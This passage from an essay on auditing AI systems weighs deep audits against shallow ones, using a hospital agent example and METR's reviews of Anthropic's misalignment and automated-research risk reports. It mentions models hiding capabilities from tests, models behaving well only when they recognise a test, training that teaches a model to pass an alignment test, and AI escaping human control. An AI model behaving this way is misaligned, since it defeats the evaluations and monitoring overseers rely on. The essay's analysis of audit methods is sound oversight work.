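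In principle, failure B could count as a risk to society because of its effect on fundamental rights. But the duty falls on the company that made the underlying model, not on the hospital, and that company would have to decide that the harm was large enough and closely enough tied to the model's advanced abilities. It seems unlikely that anyone would conclude that from one hospital's error rates.

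### METR's review of one severe risk

Clean results are hardest to interpret when auditors concentrate on a single catastrophic danger. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and supported the rating with eight claims. It claimed, for example, that its models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from tests, that serious misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

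Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

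Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but they disagreed about why. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw some examples Anthropic kept out of the public version, and because of these its monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

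Doubt about whether a company's methods would detect a high risk matters more than agreement that the risk is low. Suppose an auditor starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it isn't. A "low" rating then raises the auditor's confidence only to 93%. If the methods gave that rating just 5% of the time when the risk wasn't low, confidence would rise above 99%. In the first case, the auditor would probably gain more from improving the methods than from applying them again.

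The conclusion may also go out of date quickly, because it relies on a limit on the model's abilities that Anthropic is working to remove. A more capable model would need a different argument, about its training or its safeguards, and those are the parts Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing. If METR has a few extra weeks, it should probably spend them on those parts.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the claims in Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this, and it relied instead on later information, including its own tests. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A careful reader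 can find that sort of mistake in an afternoon, so lightweight reviews have some value, although they can't reveal what a company left out of its report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether auditors should spend their time checking companies' claims at all. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company may report good results on an alignment test when its training has only taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses, gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join in, and everyone could see which evaluators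 do good work.

That seems right for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. But the hospital already knows how to recognize and count cases of failure C, so checking the supplier's claim that the agent never mixes up records is a good use of a day.

### One deep audit or many shallow ones

Auditors with more access can learn things that a reader of reports can't. In November 2026, METR published a second pair of documents on Anthropic, this time after the company had shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

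Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. By contrast, Anthropic didn't cut anything from the October review, but that review relied on the company's own account. METR's deeper access improved its judgement but also made everyone else more dependent on that judgement.

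A deep audit can also miss problems just outside its scope. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious matter in Anthropic's report was the gap in those filters, rather than the misalignment rating or an unreleased model. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Even a flawless audit of the misalignment section would not have found this. Someone who listed every route to the model and checked that the filters were on might have found the gap in a day.

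METR has also tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered four companies but only one kind of risk, so it wouldn't necessarily have caught the missing filters either.

Whether to audit one system deeply or check many briefly depends on what a brief check can find. Suppose one of ten systems has a serious fault. A one-day check of the faulty system finds the fault 30% of the time, and a ten-day audit finds it 90% of the time. An auditor with ten days has a 30% chance of finding the fault by checking every system, but only a 9% chance by auditing one system chosen at random. The deep audit is better if the auditor is more than one-third sure which system has the fault.

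Now suppose a one-day check couldn't reveal the fault, as with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Checking all ten systems would then find nothing, so even a deep audit of one chosen at random would be better. This is the best reason for METR to spend weeks on a single danger. It doesn't apply to problems anyone can find by looking, such as a missing filter or a nurse who has stopped opening messages.

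Most audit teams face both kinds of fault, so they could start with a short check of everything, then examine more closely the items where it finds something odd or where they know a short check is worthless. They might also choose a few items at random, because a supplier that knows exactly what the hospital tests has little reason to look after anything else.

The hospital team spends the first half-day on the access logs and the next five days on B. Disconnecting the export tool takes another half-day. The team might spend three days testing A, in case the nurses stop reading again, and use the last day to read 200 randomly chosen messages and the agent's replies in full. This could reveal a failure that nobody has listed. Even if the team finds nothing wrong, by the rule of three an unlisted failure could still affect about 30 messages a day.
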